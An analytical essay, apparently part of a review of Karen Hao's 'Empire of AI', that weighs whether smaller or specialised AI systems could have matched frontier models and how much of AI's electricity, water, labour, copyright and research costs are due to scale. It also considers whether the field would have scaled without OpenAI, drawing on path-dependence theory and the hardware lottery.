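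The framework is so far a plan without results, and Ravindran and colleagues don't report a trial in which the frugal service and a frontier model advised the same farmers. The framework also relies on large models more than its title suggests. Ravindran and colleagues recommend distillation, and acknowledge using Claude to help prepare the paper. They cite the dataset FineWeb-Edu as evidence that careful filtering can replace quantity, but its makers trained the filter on some 450,000 web pages graded by a 70-billion-parameter model.

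### What general models did in 2026

Mathematics was a fair test of specialised AI, because the specialised systems had a wealthy sponsor and a head start, and general models still overtook them. In 2024 two DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one of them after three days of computing. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of six within the contestants' time limit. AlphaProof had itself started from a pretrained language model.

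Claude, a general model, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

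No specialised system was a realistic alternative here. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. General models have that breadth, unlike narrow ones. The other candidate was a person, Alessandro Maria Masullo. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a rival draft of about 900 pages that he wrote without AI. Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready, and that readers found problems in it within hours.

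The scale needed for the proof is unknown. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post on a personal blog, points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed the compute used. The title's claim may well be right, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it without that figure.

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The usual method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method was substantially faster. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a proof that lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model had found the proof, and they simplified and strengthened it. For a million numbers, the new exponent saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any overhead, so the benefit is knowledge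 rather than faster software. DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a specialised system from 2022, had found faster ways to multiply matrices of particular sizes by treating the search as a game. But 3SUM needed an argument that holds for lists of every length, and nobody had turned the search for one into a game.

General and specialised systems are more evenly matched in software verification. Also in October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Experts had needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating-system kernel, seL4. Yet specialised tools without machine learning have done some of this work for decades. In 2003 a program called Astrée took 80 minutes on a desktop computer to prove that 132,000 lines of Airbus flight-control code could not suffer certain run-time errors. Astrée suits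 control software written in a restricted style, whereas the 123 libraries are far more varied. A specialised tool was therefore an alternative for some of the properties in some of the code. Anthropic doesn't seem to have said how much compute these proofs or the 3SUM result required.

The compute used for OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is the best documented. Ravindran and colleagues cite reports that about 10,000 agents wrote roughly 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. If the model used 100 billion parameters per token, which is only a guess, writing those tokens took 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, a twelfth of GPT-3's training compute. The agents' reading of prompts and one another's work would add to that, perhaps several times over. Even so, much of the compute probably went into building the model rather than searching for the proof.

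According to the same reports, about 100 agents solved a related problem, on the Euler equations, in 50 hours, using less than 1% of the main run's agent-hours. Ravindran and colleagues infer that breaking a problem into parts can beat brute force. That may be true, but those agents still ran on a frontier model. A better candidate for a specialised route is work from 2025, in which a team including Tristan Buckmaster and DeepMind researchers used small neural networks, built to satisfy the equations of fluid flow, to find possible breakdowns in related equations. People still have to prove that the breakdowns such networks find are real.

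Some results were cheap once the model existed. OpenAI said it solved ten problems that had seen no progress for a decade, spending less than $2,000 on each (Willison, 2026). Willison adds that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

### Small models that learned from large ones

Distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher", makes it hard to treat small models as independent of large ones. In ordinary training, a model learns only which token came next in the text. A teacher can also supply the probability it gives to every other token, so the student learns which alternatives were plausible. Or the student can learn from the teacher's written solutions, as DeepSeek's smaller models did from R1.

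Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialised model from 2025 that writes proofs in Lean, depended indirectly on larger models. Its version with 8 billion parameters beat a DeepSeek prover eighty times larger on a test of school competition problems. But its developers started from Qwen3-8B, a general model that Alibaba had trained partly on the outputs of its own larger models.

Ravindran and colleagues describe a second kind of dependence. In several studies, a model trained with reinforcement learning did better than its base model on a single attempt, but the base model caught up when both were allowed many attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. If so, a laboratory can't make up for weak pretraining with better reinforcement learning. The best-known of these studies dates from 2025, and its findings may not hold for the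 much longer reinforcement learning that laboratories have used since.

Small models' dependence on large teachers supports a narrower claim than defenders of scaling sometimes make, because one large teacher may be enough for a great many small models. Suppose training a teacher takes 10²⁵ FLOP and training a student takes 10²³. If the teacher has only one student, the total compute behind that student is about a hundred times the compute for its own training. If a thousand students share the teacher, each one's share of the teacher's compute is 10²² FLOP, a tenth of its own training. AlphaFold, GraphCast and the statistical models for electricity demand were trained without a large language model as a teacher.

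### Whether small models catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, predict that the advantage of large budgets will shrink. They compare a frontier developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Both follow the same scaling law:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × compute^(−0.155)

Better chips and better algorithms multiply what a dollar buys by about 3.9 each year, for both developers. The frontier developer also spends 3.6 times more money each year, so its effective compute grows fourteenfold. Working the formula through gives these figures:

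| Years since both spent $1,000 | Frontier budget | Gap in loss | Meek model's avoidable loss, relative to the frontier's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.9 times |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 7 times |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 19 times |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then closes, because both models approach the floor of 1.7. With the older 2020 scaling law, it peaks after about ten years.

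The last column, which the paper doesn't emphasise, supports the opposite conclusion. The meek developer's avoidable loss, the part above the floor, keeps growing relative to the frontier developer's. Which column matters depends on the task. If one model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and another 95%, they look almost equal on a single step, but over twenty steps the first succeeds 82% of the time and the second 36%. Gundlach and colleagues find the same effect in their own model, where large developers keep their advantage for longer on tasks with more steps. They also concede that tiny differences in loss may correspond to large differences in ability, and that they are unsure whether the prediction holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or on synthetic data.

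The data are mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use, the best have moved much closer to the overall leaders on the MMLU-Pro test. When models are compared by number of parameters instead, the gap seems to be steady or growing. Cheap models also improve partly through distillation from frontier models, so some of the convergence depends on the frontier. The formula also assumes that developers with small budgets get better algorithms every year at no cost. If those algorithms come from large laboratories' experiments, they would have arrived more slowly without those laboratories.

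Followers were close behind by late 2026. Raschka calculated in December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about three months, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, trailed by about six. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. But an open model isn't necessarily a small one. Kimi K2, from 2025, has a trillion parameters and was trained with about ten times as much compute as GPT-3. The short lag is good news for a country or company that would rather wait than race, but it is little evidence of what anyone could have done if nobody had gone first.

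### Which benefits needed scale

Giant models were not necessary for predicting protein shapes, forecasting weather and electricity demand, recognising speech in one language or estimating many medical risks. They were also unnecessary for most routine sorting and extraction of text, although today's best small tools for that work often start from expensive pretraining.

Scale was necessary for general coding agents, research mathematics across many fields, proofs about varied and unfamiliar software, and assistants that can take on whatever a user brings, in the sense that nobody had another working method by 2026. That doesn't establish how much scale was necessary, and most of the 2026 Claude models used less than outsiders had assumed.

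For several of the benefits people care about most, the evidence doesn't show whether smaller or specialised systems would have been enough. In education, Varoquaux and colleagues cite a very simple method that beat heavier ones at tracking what a student has learned. That can help choose the next exercise, but explaining why an answer is wrong is a different task. In medicine, a small model can estimate a known risk, but a patient with unexplained symptoms may need a broader system. In drug discovery, AlphaFold handles one step of a long process, and nobody has compared specialised and general systems across the whole of it. Settling these cases would take trials that give a specialised team and a general model the same problem, budget and time.

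## What scaling has cost and how much of the cost is due to scale

Hao blames scale for most of the harm she describes. She told Drilled, a climate news outlet, that Silicon Valley's large models are the costliest form of AI and that their unclear benefits don't justify the cost. But a company that trains a bigger model doesn't have to run it on turbines without permits or hire contractors who pay workers $2 an hour. Some of the harm comes from training ever larger models, some from running them for more than a billion people, and some from decisions a company could change without giving up any chips.

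### Electricity

The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of the world's total. *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centers* (Borenstein, 2026) reports a United Nations University estimate of 448 TWh for 2025, so even the current figure is uncertain by about 8%. Both totals cover everything data centres do, including email and video, but AI accounts for much of the growth. Electricity use rose 50% in 2025 at AI-focused data centres and 17% at data centres overall.

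American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, according to *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). It forecasts 649 TWh for 2030, within a range of 521 to 843. Much of the uncertainty is about how busy AI servers will be answering users. The forecast rises by 133 TWh if the servers are assumed to be busier and to draw more power when idle. The load is also very uneven, and the largest data centres already take 10% or more of the electricity sold in at least four states, according to *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026).

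### Training and use at one company

No frontier laboratory fully discloses how its energy use divides between making models and running them, but OpenAI's spending allows a rough estimate. Epoch AI put that spending at about $7 billion in 2024, with $5 billion going to research and training and the other $2 billion presumably going mostly to serving users. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes only about $500 million of the $5 billion to the final training runs of released models.

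Converting dollars into energy requires some assumptions about how hard the chips work. Smith and colleagues assume that an AI server draws 20% of its rated power when idle. They also assume that training servers run at 80% of capacity and, by 2030, servers answering users run at 20%. If power rises in a straight line from idle to full load, then

power for training = 20% + (80% × 80%) = 84% of the rated power

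power for serving users = 20% + (80% × 20%) = 36% of the rated power

If each dollar also bought the same amount of server capacity, OpenAI's energy in 2024 divides roughly like this:

| Purpose | Spending | Share of spending | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | 7% | 9% |
| Experiments and other research | $4.5 billion | 64% | 77% |
| Serving users | $2 billion | 29% | 15% |

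The share for experiments is probably too high, because chips are idle more often during experiments than in a final run. If research servers ran at 40% of capacity, serving users would take about 21% of the energy. Either way, developing models took far more energy than running them. The balance seems similar at Anthropic, where less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

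Epoch AI notes that other companies use much of the world's AI compute, so these proportions don't apply to the whole industry. The energy used to serve users also depends on scale, because a model that uses ten times as many parameters for each token needs about ten times the compute to write the same answer.

### Why efficiency hasn't reduced the total

A single chatbot message uses very little energy. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A microwave oven uses more in ten seconds. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year.

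Yet AI-focused data centres used 1.5 times as much electricity in 2025 as in 2024. If each task took a tenth of the energy, they would have done about fifteen times as much work. This figure is only illustrative, because the data centres also train models, but it shows how growth in use can outweigh even large energy savings.

Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. If efficiency halves both the energy something takes and its price, and people buy more than twice as much of it, total energy use rises. Cheaper AI has also made new uses affordable, such as video generation and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. Laboratories also tend to use the savings to make better models, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla.

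More efficient methods might not have avoided the environmental harm. They would have produced more for each unit of electricity, but the industry might have used just as much. Reducing total electricity use probably requires a limit on something such as emissions, or a higher price for power.

### Gas plants and air pollution

By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 gas plants at American data centres, with a combined capacity of over 115 gigawatts, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). That is more than twice California's peak demand. Only 4.9 gigawatts were operating, and another 15.8 were under construction. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such capacity worldwide by 2030, so most of the announced capacity probably won't be running by then.

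Developers build these gas plants mainly to save time. A grid connection can take as long as a decade, and they will pay extra to avoid the wait. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that data centres' demand for power is growing 19% a year while the grid grows 2%. The speed of scaling therefore explains the use of gas better than its size does, since a company willing to wait could run the same number of chips on a cleaner supply. But size matters too. As Meta expanded its plans for a Louisiana data centre, the local utility increased the number of gas plants it planned from three to ten (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). Meta's emissions rose 45% in a year.

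Data centres still produce less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. The IEA expects data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes a year by 2035, while *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026) gives a forecast of nearly 400 million by 2030.

The clearest local harm is in Memphis, where xAI has used dozens of gas turbines since 2024, some without permits. The turbines powered Colossus, the data centre that trained xAI's Grok 4 model. An analysis by University of Tennessee researchers for *TIME*, cited by Ostrovsky, found that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived. Training a large model created the demand for power, but xAI chose to put the turbines near people's homes and, reportedly, to run them without pollution controls.

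### The water dispute

*Empire of AI* describes a data centre that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people on the outskirts of Santiago, Chile. Google's application gave a figure of 169 litres of drinking water a second. Hao originally wrote that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the entire population of Cerrillos.

Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, D.C. (WIRED, 2025), thought this was impossible. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley (2025) pointed out that Hao's figures left each resident with about 0.2 litres a day, a tenth of what an adult needs to drink. He suspected that someone had recorded cubic metres (1,000 litres each) as litres.

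He was right. Hao (2025) traced the mistake to a Chilean government document that gave the wrong unit, thanked Masley and took responsibility for not checking whether the number made sense. Her corrected calculation, published on 17 December 2025, is:

- Google's maximum: 169 litres a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year
- Cerrillos residents in 2019: 5.10 billion litres
- Ratio: 1.045

The book now says that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

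Masley had accused Hao of a larger error, a factor of 4,500, because he also objected to her use of the maximum. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had permission to take the same amount per day but used only about 20% of it. From this he estimated that the Chilean site would use 0.22 times as much water as the residents of Cerrillos. His arithmetic is a little loose, since elsewhere in the post he rounds the likely use up to a million gallons a day, which would make the ratio 0.27.

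Hao kept the maximum figure. She argues that scientists haven't agreed on how much to reduce it, and that companies sometimes ask for more water later, as Amazon did when it requested a 48% increase at three data centres in Spain. "Could use" is a fair description of what a permit allows, and one site in Oregon is weak evidence about Chile. Still, readers would be better off with both the maximum and a likely figure.

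Hao also corrected a global projection. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The study she cited, from the University of California, Riverside, gave that range for withdrawal, which includes water that power plants take from a river and put back. Its estimate for consumption, meaning water that evaporates, was about 9% as large. The book now says "use" and explains that the total includes water for generating electricity. Masley still disagrees with parts of the chapter, but he commended Hao for the changes and thinks readers now understand the subject better.

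After the corrections, Hao's claim is much smaller but still serious. During a long drought, Google sought permission to take as much drinking water from a public supply as all the residents of a municipality used. The residents had good reason to object. But Google applied in 2019, before GPT-3 existed, so the project is a poor example of the harm done by scaling language models. The water use also depended on Google's choice of cooling system. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would restart its application with an air-cooled design, after a Chilean court partly reversed its permit. Air cooling uses less water but usually more electricity.

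### Data workers and copied books

The best-documented wages for data work in Kenya are several years old. *TIME* reported in 2023 that workers at the contractor Sama took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI train a safety filter. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour under contracts worth about $200,000 in total. If workers received at most $2 of every $12.50, they earned no more than $32,000 in total. OpenAI could have paid them ten times as much for less than $300,000 extra, compared with the roughly $5 million it had cost to train GPT-3.

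Scale helps explain why OpenAI needed the labels, but it doesn't explain the wages. Laboratories pay well for other kinds of data work. Mercor, which recruits specialists to write and grade training material, said in 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average.

Copyright is more closely tied to scale, because large models need trillions of tokens. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge, William Alsup, had ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He also ruled that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought, so the piracy wasn't necessary even for a company that wanted millions of books. The law remained unsettled. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, another federal judge, Vince Chhabria,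 ruled for Meta in a similar case but warned that training on protected work without permission would often be illegal.

Paying for all the training text would have made scaling much more expensive. A training set of 15 trillion tokens is as long as about 115 million books. At $3,000 per book-length of text, it would cost around $350 billion. Ordinary licences would surely cost much less than a settlement for piracy, but even at $10 per book-length, the total would be more than $1 billion.

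### Memory chips, power bills and the ballot

AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and manufacturers can't make enough of it. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) cites a forecast by the market researcher IDC that the average smartphone price will rise about 29% in 2026. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. The price rise is among the hardest of these costs to blame on bad management, because better wages or a different data center site would not free up any memory. But companies need memory to serve users as well as to train models, so the rise can't all be attributed to bigger models.

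The effect on electricity bills is less clear. Between 2020 and 2025, prices in states with many data centres often rose less than the national average, perhaps because the extra sales helped to pay for existing power lines. But that may be changing. According to an independent market monitor cited by Ostrovsky, data centres accounted for up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest.

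On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complained about bills, water and air pollution. In *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Masley argues that data centres aren't especially resource-intensive. The national totals mostly support him so far, since AI uses only a few percent of American electricity and air conditioning uses 12%. But the votes were local, and a small national share doesn't help people who live beside a data centre's turbines. The votes were also about sites, so they may move some projects elsewhere without making any model smaller.

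### The cost to research

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies built 96% of the largest models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Much of this shift happened before GPT-3, so the fashion for large language models can't be the only cause. High salaries and the earlier success of deep learning must explain much of it.

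University researchers also lack chips. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 of them and found that few had access to the newest GPUs. The paper's experiments nonetheless reproduced a billion-parameter language model in 18 days on four GPUs. That is enough computing power to test many ideas, but not to find out whether they work at the frontier.

There is some evidence that the field has narrowed. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the variety of topics in AI papers and found that it had stopped growing. Companies' papers covered a narrower range of topics than universities' papers and had more influence. This supports Hao's complaint that industry money crowds out other methods, although this study too covers a period before the race to build large language models. Hao goes too far when she tells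 Drilled that AI research was heading in "the exact opposite direction" before ChatGPT, towards smaller models. Some researchers were working on smaller models, but the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing for a decade.

Companies have also become more secretive. Hao recalls that they once had to let researchers publish to recruit them. OpenAI then argued that openness could be dangerous, and other companies found they could keep their best people without being open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the project changed its questions in between. DeepSeek publishes detailed accounts of very large models, so scale doesn't technically require secrecy, but an expensive training run does give a company more to protect.

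The contrary view is that industry made the field much bigger, so universities lost share without doing less research. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* supports this. The number of AI publications more than doubled between 2013 and 2023. Universities still produced more of the most-cited papers than companies, even though companies built nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024. Companies also gave researchers free software and models that no university could have afforded to train. Both effects are probably real. A bigger field can produce more work on neglected methods and still leave them further behind, because the money and chips for testing ideas at scale go elsewhere.

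### If the returns disappoint

The financial cost depends on whether customers keep buying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Anthropic is in no immediate trouble, since it had $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of the year. However, its revenue has to keep growing fast to cover its commitments.

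Anthropic's investors chose this risk and could make a great deal of money from it, but people who didn't choose it may share the losses. The IEA says that data centre construction has outgrown what companies can pay for themselves and now depends on the capital markets, so a slump could also hurt lenders and pension savers. It would leave less to salvage than the telecoms crash of 2000, because the fibre-optic cables that survived that crash remained useful for decades, whereas Smith and colleagues assume that an AI chip lasts about five years. The gas plants would last much longer than the chips, and if a data centre closed early, a utility might try to recover the cost of the plants from its remaining customers.

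## Whether the field would have scaled without OpenAI

OpenAI's decision to scale explains few of these costs if another company would have trained the same models six months later, but most of them if nobody else would have done so for fifteen years. People who call scaling inevitable often don't separate whether it would have happened from when and how. There is good evidence that somebody would have scaled within a few years, but much less about how long the delay would have been, how fast scaling would have gone, which company would have led, or how much money would have been left for other research.

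### Large models before GPT-3

Baidu found scaling laws two years before OpenAI published its own. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues used about 50 years of GPU time to train models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on increasingly large datasets. In all four areas, error fell along a power law with an exponent between 0.07 and 0.35, so doubling the data cut the error by between 5% and 22%. Better network designs reduced the error but didn't make it fall faster as the data grew. The paper recommended "continued computational scaling".

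Baidu was slow to act on this discovery. It released its first language model of GPT-3's size four years later, after OpenAI had shown with GPT-3 what such a model could do. The discovery was also not wholly independent of the people who later scaled models at OpenAI, since one of the systems Hestness and colleagues tested was Deep Speech 2, which Dario Amodei had helped build at Baidu.

By 2019 several companies were training language models much larger than GPT-2. *Megatron-LM* (2019) describes how Nvidia used 512 GPUs to train one with 8.3 billion parameters. A month later Google's T5 reached 11 billion. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reports that T5 got the best results on many tests when its simple method was "combined with scale". On 10 February 2020 Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters, and called it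 the largest language model ever published, according to BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020).

| Date | Company | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google | original transformer | 0.2 billion |
| February 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion |
| September 2019 | Nvidia | Megatron-LM | 8.3 billion |
| October 2019 | Google | T5 | 11 billion |
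| January 2020 | Google | Meena | 2.6 billion |
| February 2020 | Microsoft | Turing-NLG | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | OpenAI | GPT-3 | 175 billion |

The table makes GPT-3 look further ahead than it was. Google's chatbot Meena was small but took 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022). That is about a third of GPT-3's compute, and Google used it four months earlier.

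DeepMind was also scaling up language models. Geoffrey Irving, who left OpenAI for DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues there started soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 then added "an organizational push". A senior OpenAI employee said that the company held back the GPT-3 paper for months, and that people there worried during that time that another laboratory would publish first.

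Some of this work would not have happened without OpenAI. Nvidia modelled its largest network on GPT-2, Microsoft had invested in OpenAI seven months before announcing Turing-NLG, and Irving had just come from OpenAI. Google's work is better evidence that the field would have scaled anyway, because Google had invented the transformer and made its own chips. Sutskever left Google to help found OpenAI, and Amodei worked at Google before joining him, so without OpenAI they might have argued for scaling inside Google.

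### Signs that the others would have stopped

The large models of 2019 and early 2020 didn't convince everyone that a much larger one was worth building. Gwern Branwen recalls in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the results from Megatron, T5, Meena and Turing-NLG had made him suspect that returns were starting to shrink. He thought by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. If someone so interested in scaling read the results this way, a research director at Google could easily have done the same and stopped at 20 billion parameters.

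Five months after GPT-3 appeared, Branwen noted that nobody else had published a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) larger than Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters. He thought Google Brain was too focused on products to risk building one, and that OpenAI's competitors had the money and chips but lacked "the courage of their convictions". He doubted that GPT-3 would start an arms race.

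Branwen was right that other companies hesitated but wrong about how long they would. He made his count on 26 October 2020, and DeepMind began training the 280-billion-parameter Gopher the next month. DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year, so an outsider counting published models in 2020 would have underestimated how many companies were trying to scale.

Google was also cautious about letting people use what it built. It published T5's code, data and trained parameters, but VentureBeat's *Microsoft trains world's largest Transformer language model* mentions that only private demonstrations of Meena were available. Cottier finds that excitement about GPT-3 took off when people began posting on Twitter what they had done with it, some time after the paper came out. If Google had built the first model like GPT-3 and shown it only to a few visitors, its competitors might have taken much longer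 to copy it.

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a summary of Cottier's research, estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another laboratory would have matched one or the other in about six months, with a 90% range of one to eighteen months. In this account, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, and lacked only the knowledge of how useful such a model would be.

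Cottier also estimates that GPT-3 came eleven months earlier than people in the field would have expected. This is a weighted average of three very different figures:

| Method | Months early | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in compute for the average notable system | 25 | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for systems that use ten times the average | 2 | 50% |
| A remark by one researcher who trained large models | 12 | 20% |

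The middle row seems the most relevant, since frontier companies had always used far more compute than the average, and it suggests that GPT-3 was barely early. But all these estimates assume that OpenAI had already published GPT-2. They measure how much GPT-3 sped up OpenAI's competitors, which is a smaller question than what those competitors would have done if OpenAI had never existed.

### Whether technology has a timetable

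Technological determinism is the view that technologies develop by a logic of their own and arrive once their components are available, no matter who assembles them. The roboticist Hans Moravec reasoned this way in 1998. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes his argument that a lack of affordable computing power was holding AI back, and that affordable machines to rival a human would arrive in the 2020s. Several companies converged on large transformers within a year, as a determinist would expect.

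Long delays between having the means and using them would count against the theory, and AI has had at least one. Branwen believes that the world's computers and science budgets could have produced something like GPT-3 decades earlier, but the owners of supercomputers reserved them for physics and wouldn't have let anyone use one for years on neural networks. He probably overstates how much earlier, because the transformer and a web full of text did not exist yet. Still, Moravec's timetable depended on when researchers could afford their own hardware, and therefore on who controlled the hardware they couldn't afford.

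### How a field gets locked in

Path dependence can explain why a field settles on one technology even if another would have served it better. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone joins it. A dog running into the road on the first morning might decide which side wins, so the outcome isn't evidence that the winning side was better.

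Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives one of Arthur's numerical examples. In it, two technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them, and each new adopter picks whichever is worth more at the time.

| People who have already adopted it | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to the next adopter | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of B to the next adopter | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

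The first person to choose between A and B compares a payoff of 10 with one of 4 and chooses A. The second compares slightly more than 10 with 4 and also chooses A, as does everyone after that. By the time 90 people have adopted A, it is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if they had all chosen it. If A is scaling and B is a neglected method that learns from less data, every laboratory has acted sensibly, but the field is worse off than if they had all chosen B.

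In this example A wins whoever goes first, so the outcome doesn't depend on an accident. In another version of Arthur's model, chance decides the winner. Half the adopters initially prefer A by 2 points, the other half prefer B by 2 points, and each technology gains 1 point for every ten people who adopt it. Once either is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who initially preferred the other choose it.

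These two versions support different parts of Karen Hao's case. In the first, the field adopts the inferior technology, but it would have done so without OpenAI. In the second, an early mover such as OpenAI could determine which technology the field adopts, but neither technology is better for everyone. A critic who blames OpenAI for locking the field into the wrong method needs evidence both that a better method was available and that OpenAI's influence decided the outcome.

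Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two economists who doubt that bad lock-in is common, point out that someone who owned B could pay people to try it. If the values rise evenly between the columns, winning over the first twenty adopters would cost about 63 points. Over a hundred adopters, B would produce about 390 points more than A, so the investment would be well worth making. But the owner would have to know this in advance, and Puffert replies that people usually can't when a technology is new. In 2017 nobody knew what scaling or its alternatives would be worth. Many of the alternatives were also published ideas with no owner who could profit from subsidising them.

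Scaling has the features that tend to lock a technology in. Models, chips and software have to fit together, data centres are expensive to abandon, and each user improves the tools for the next. Nvidia released the software behind Megatron-LM, and Cottier found that developers used it for Meta's OPT-175B, BLOOM and several other large models.

Still, lock-in doesn't prove that the losing technology was any good. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the QWERTY keyboard the usual example of a standard that outlived its purpose. Liebowitz and Margolis later showed that the experiments favouring its main competitor, the Dvorak keyboard, were dubious, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Critics of scaling are in a weaker position than David, who could point to a finished alternative.

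Laboratories have changed course quickly several times, by training smaller models on more data, adopting mixture-of-experts designs and turning to reinforcement learning. But each change used the chips they already owned. The case for lock-in would be much weaker if they also readily switched to a better method that made most of those chips useless.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than competing ideas. Ordinary processors are slow at the multiplication neural networks need because they handle instructions more or less one at a time. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but deep networks became practical only after people repurposed video-game chips.

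In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers were symbolists, and the field's favourite programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited their logical rules well and neural networks badly. Symbolic AI may therefore have owed some of its long lead to its tools, which complicates Hao's account of commercial money starving the symbolic approach.

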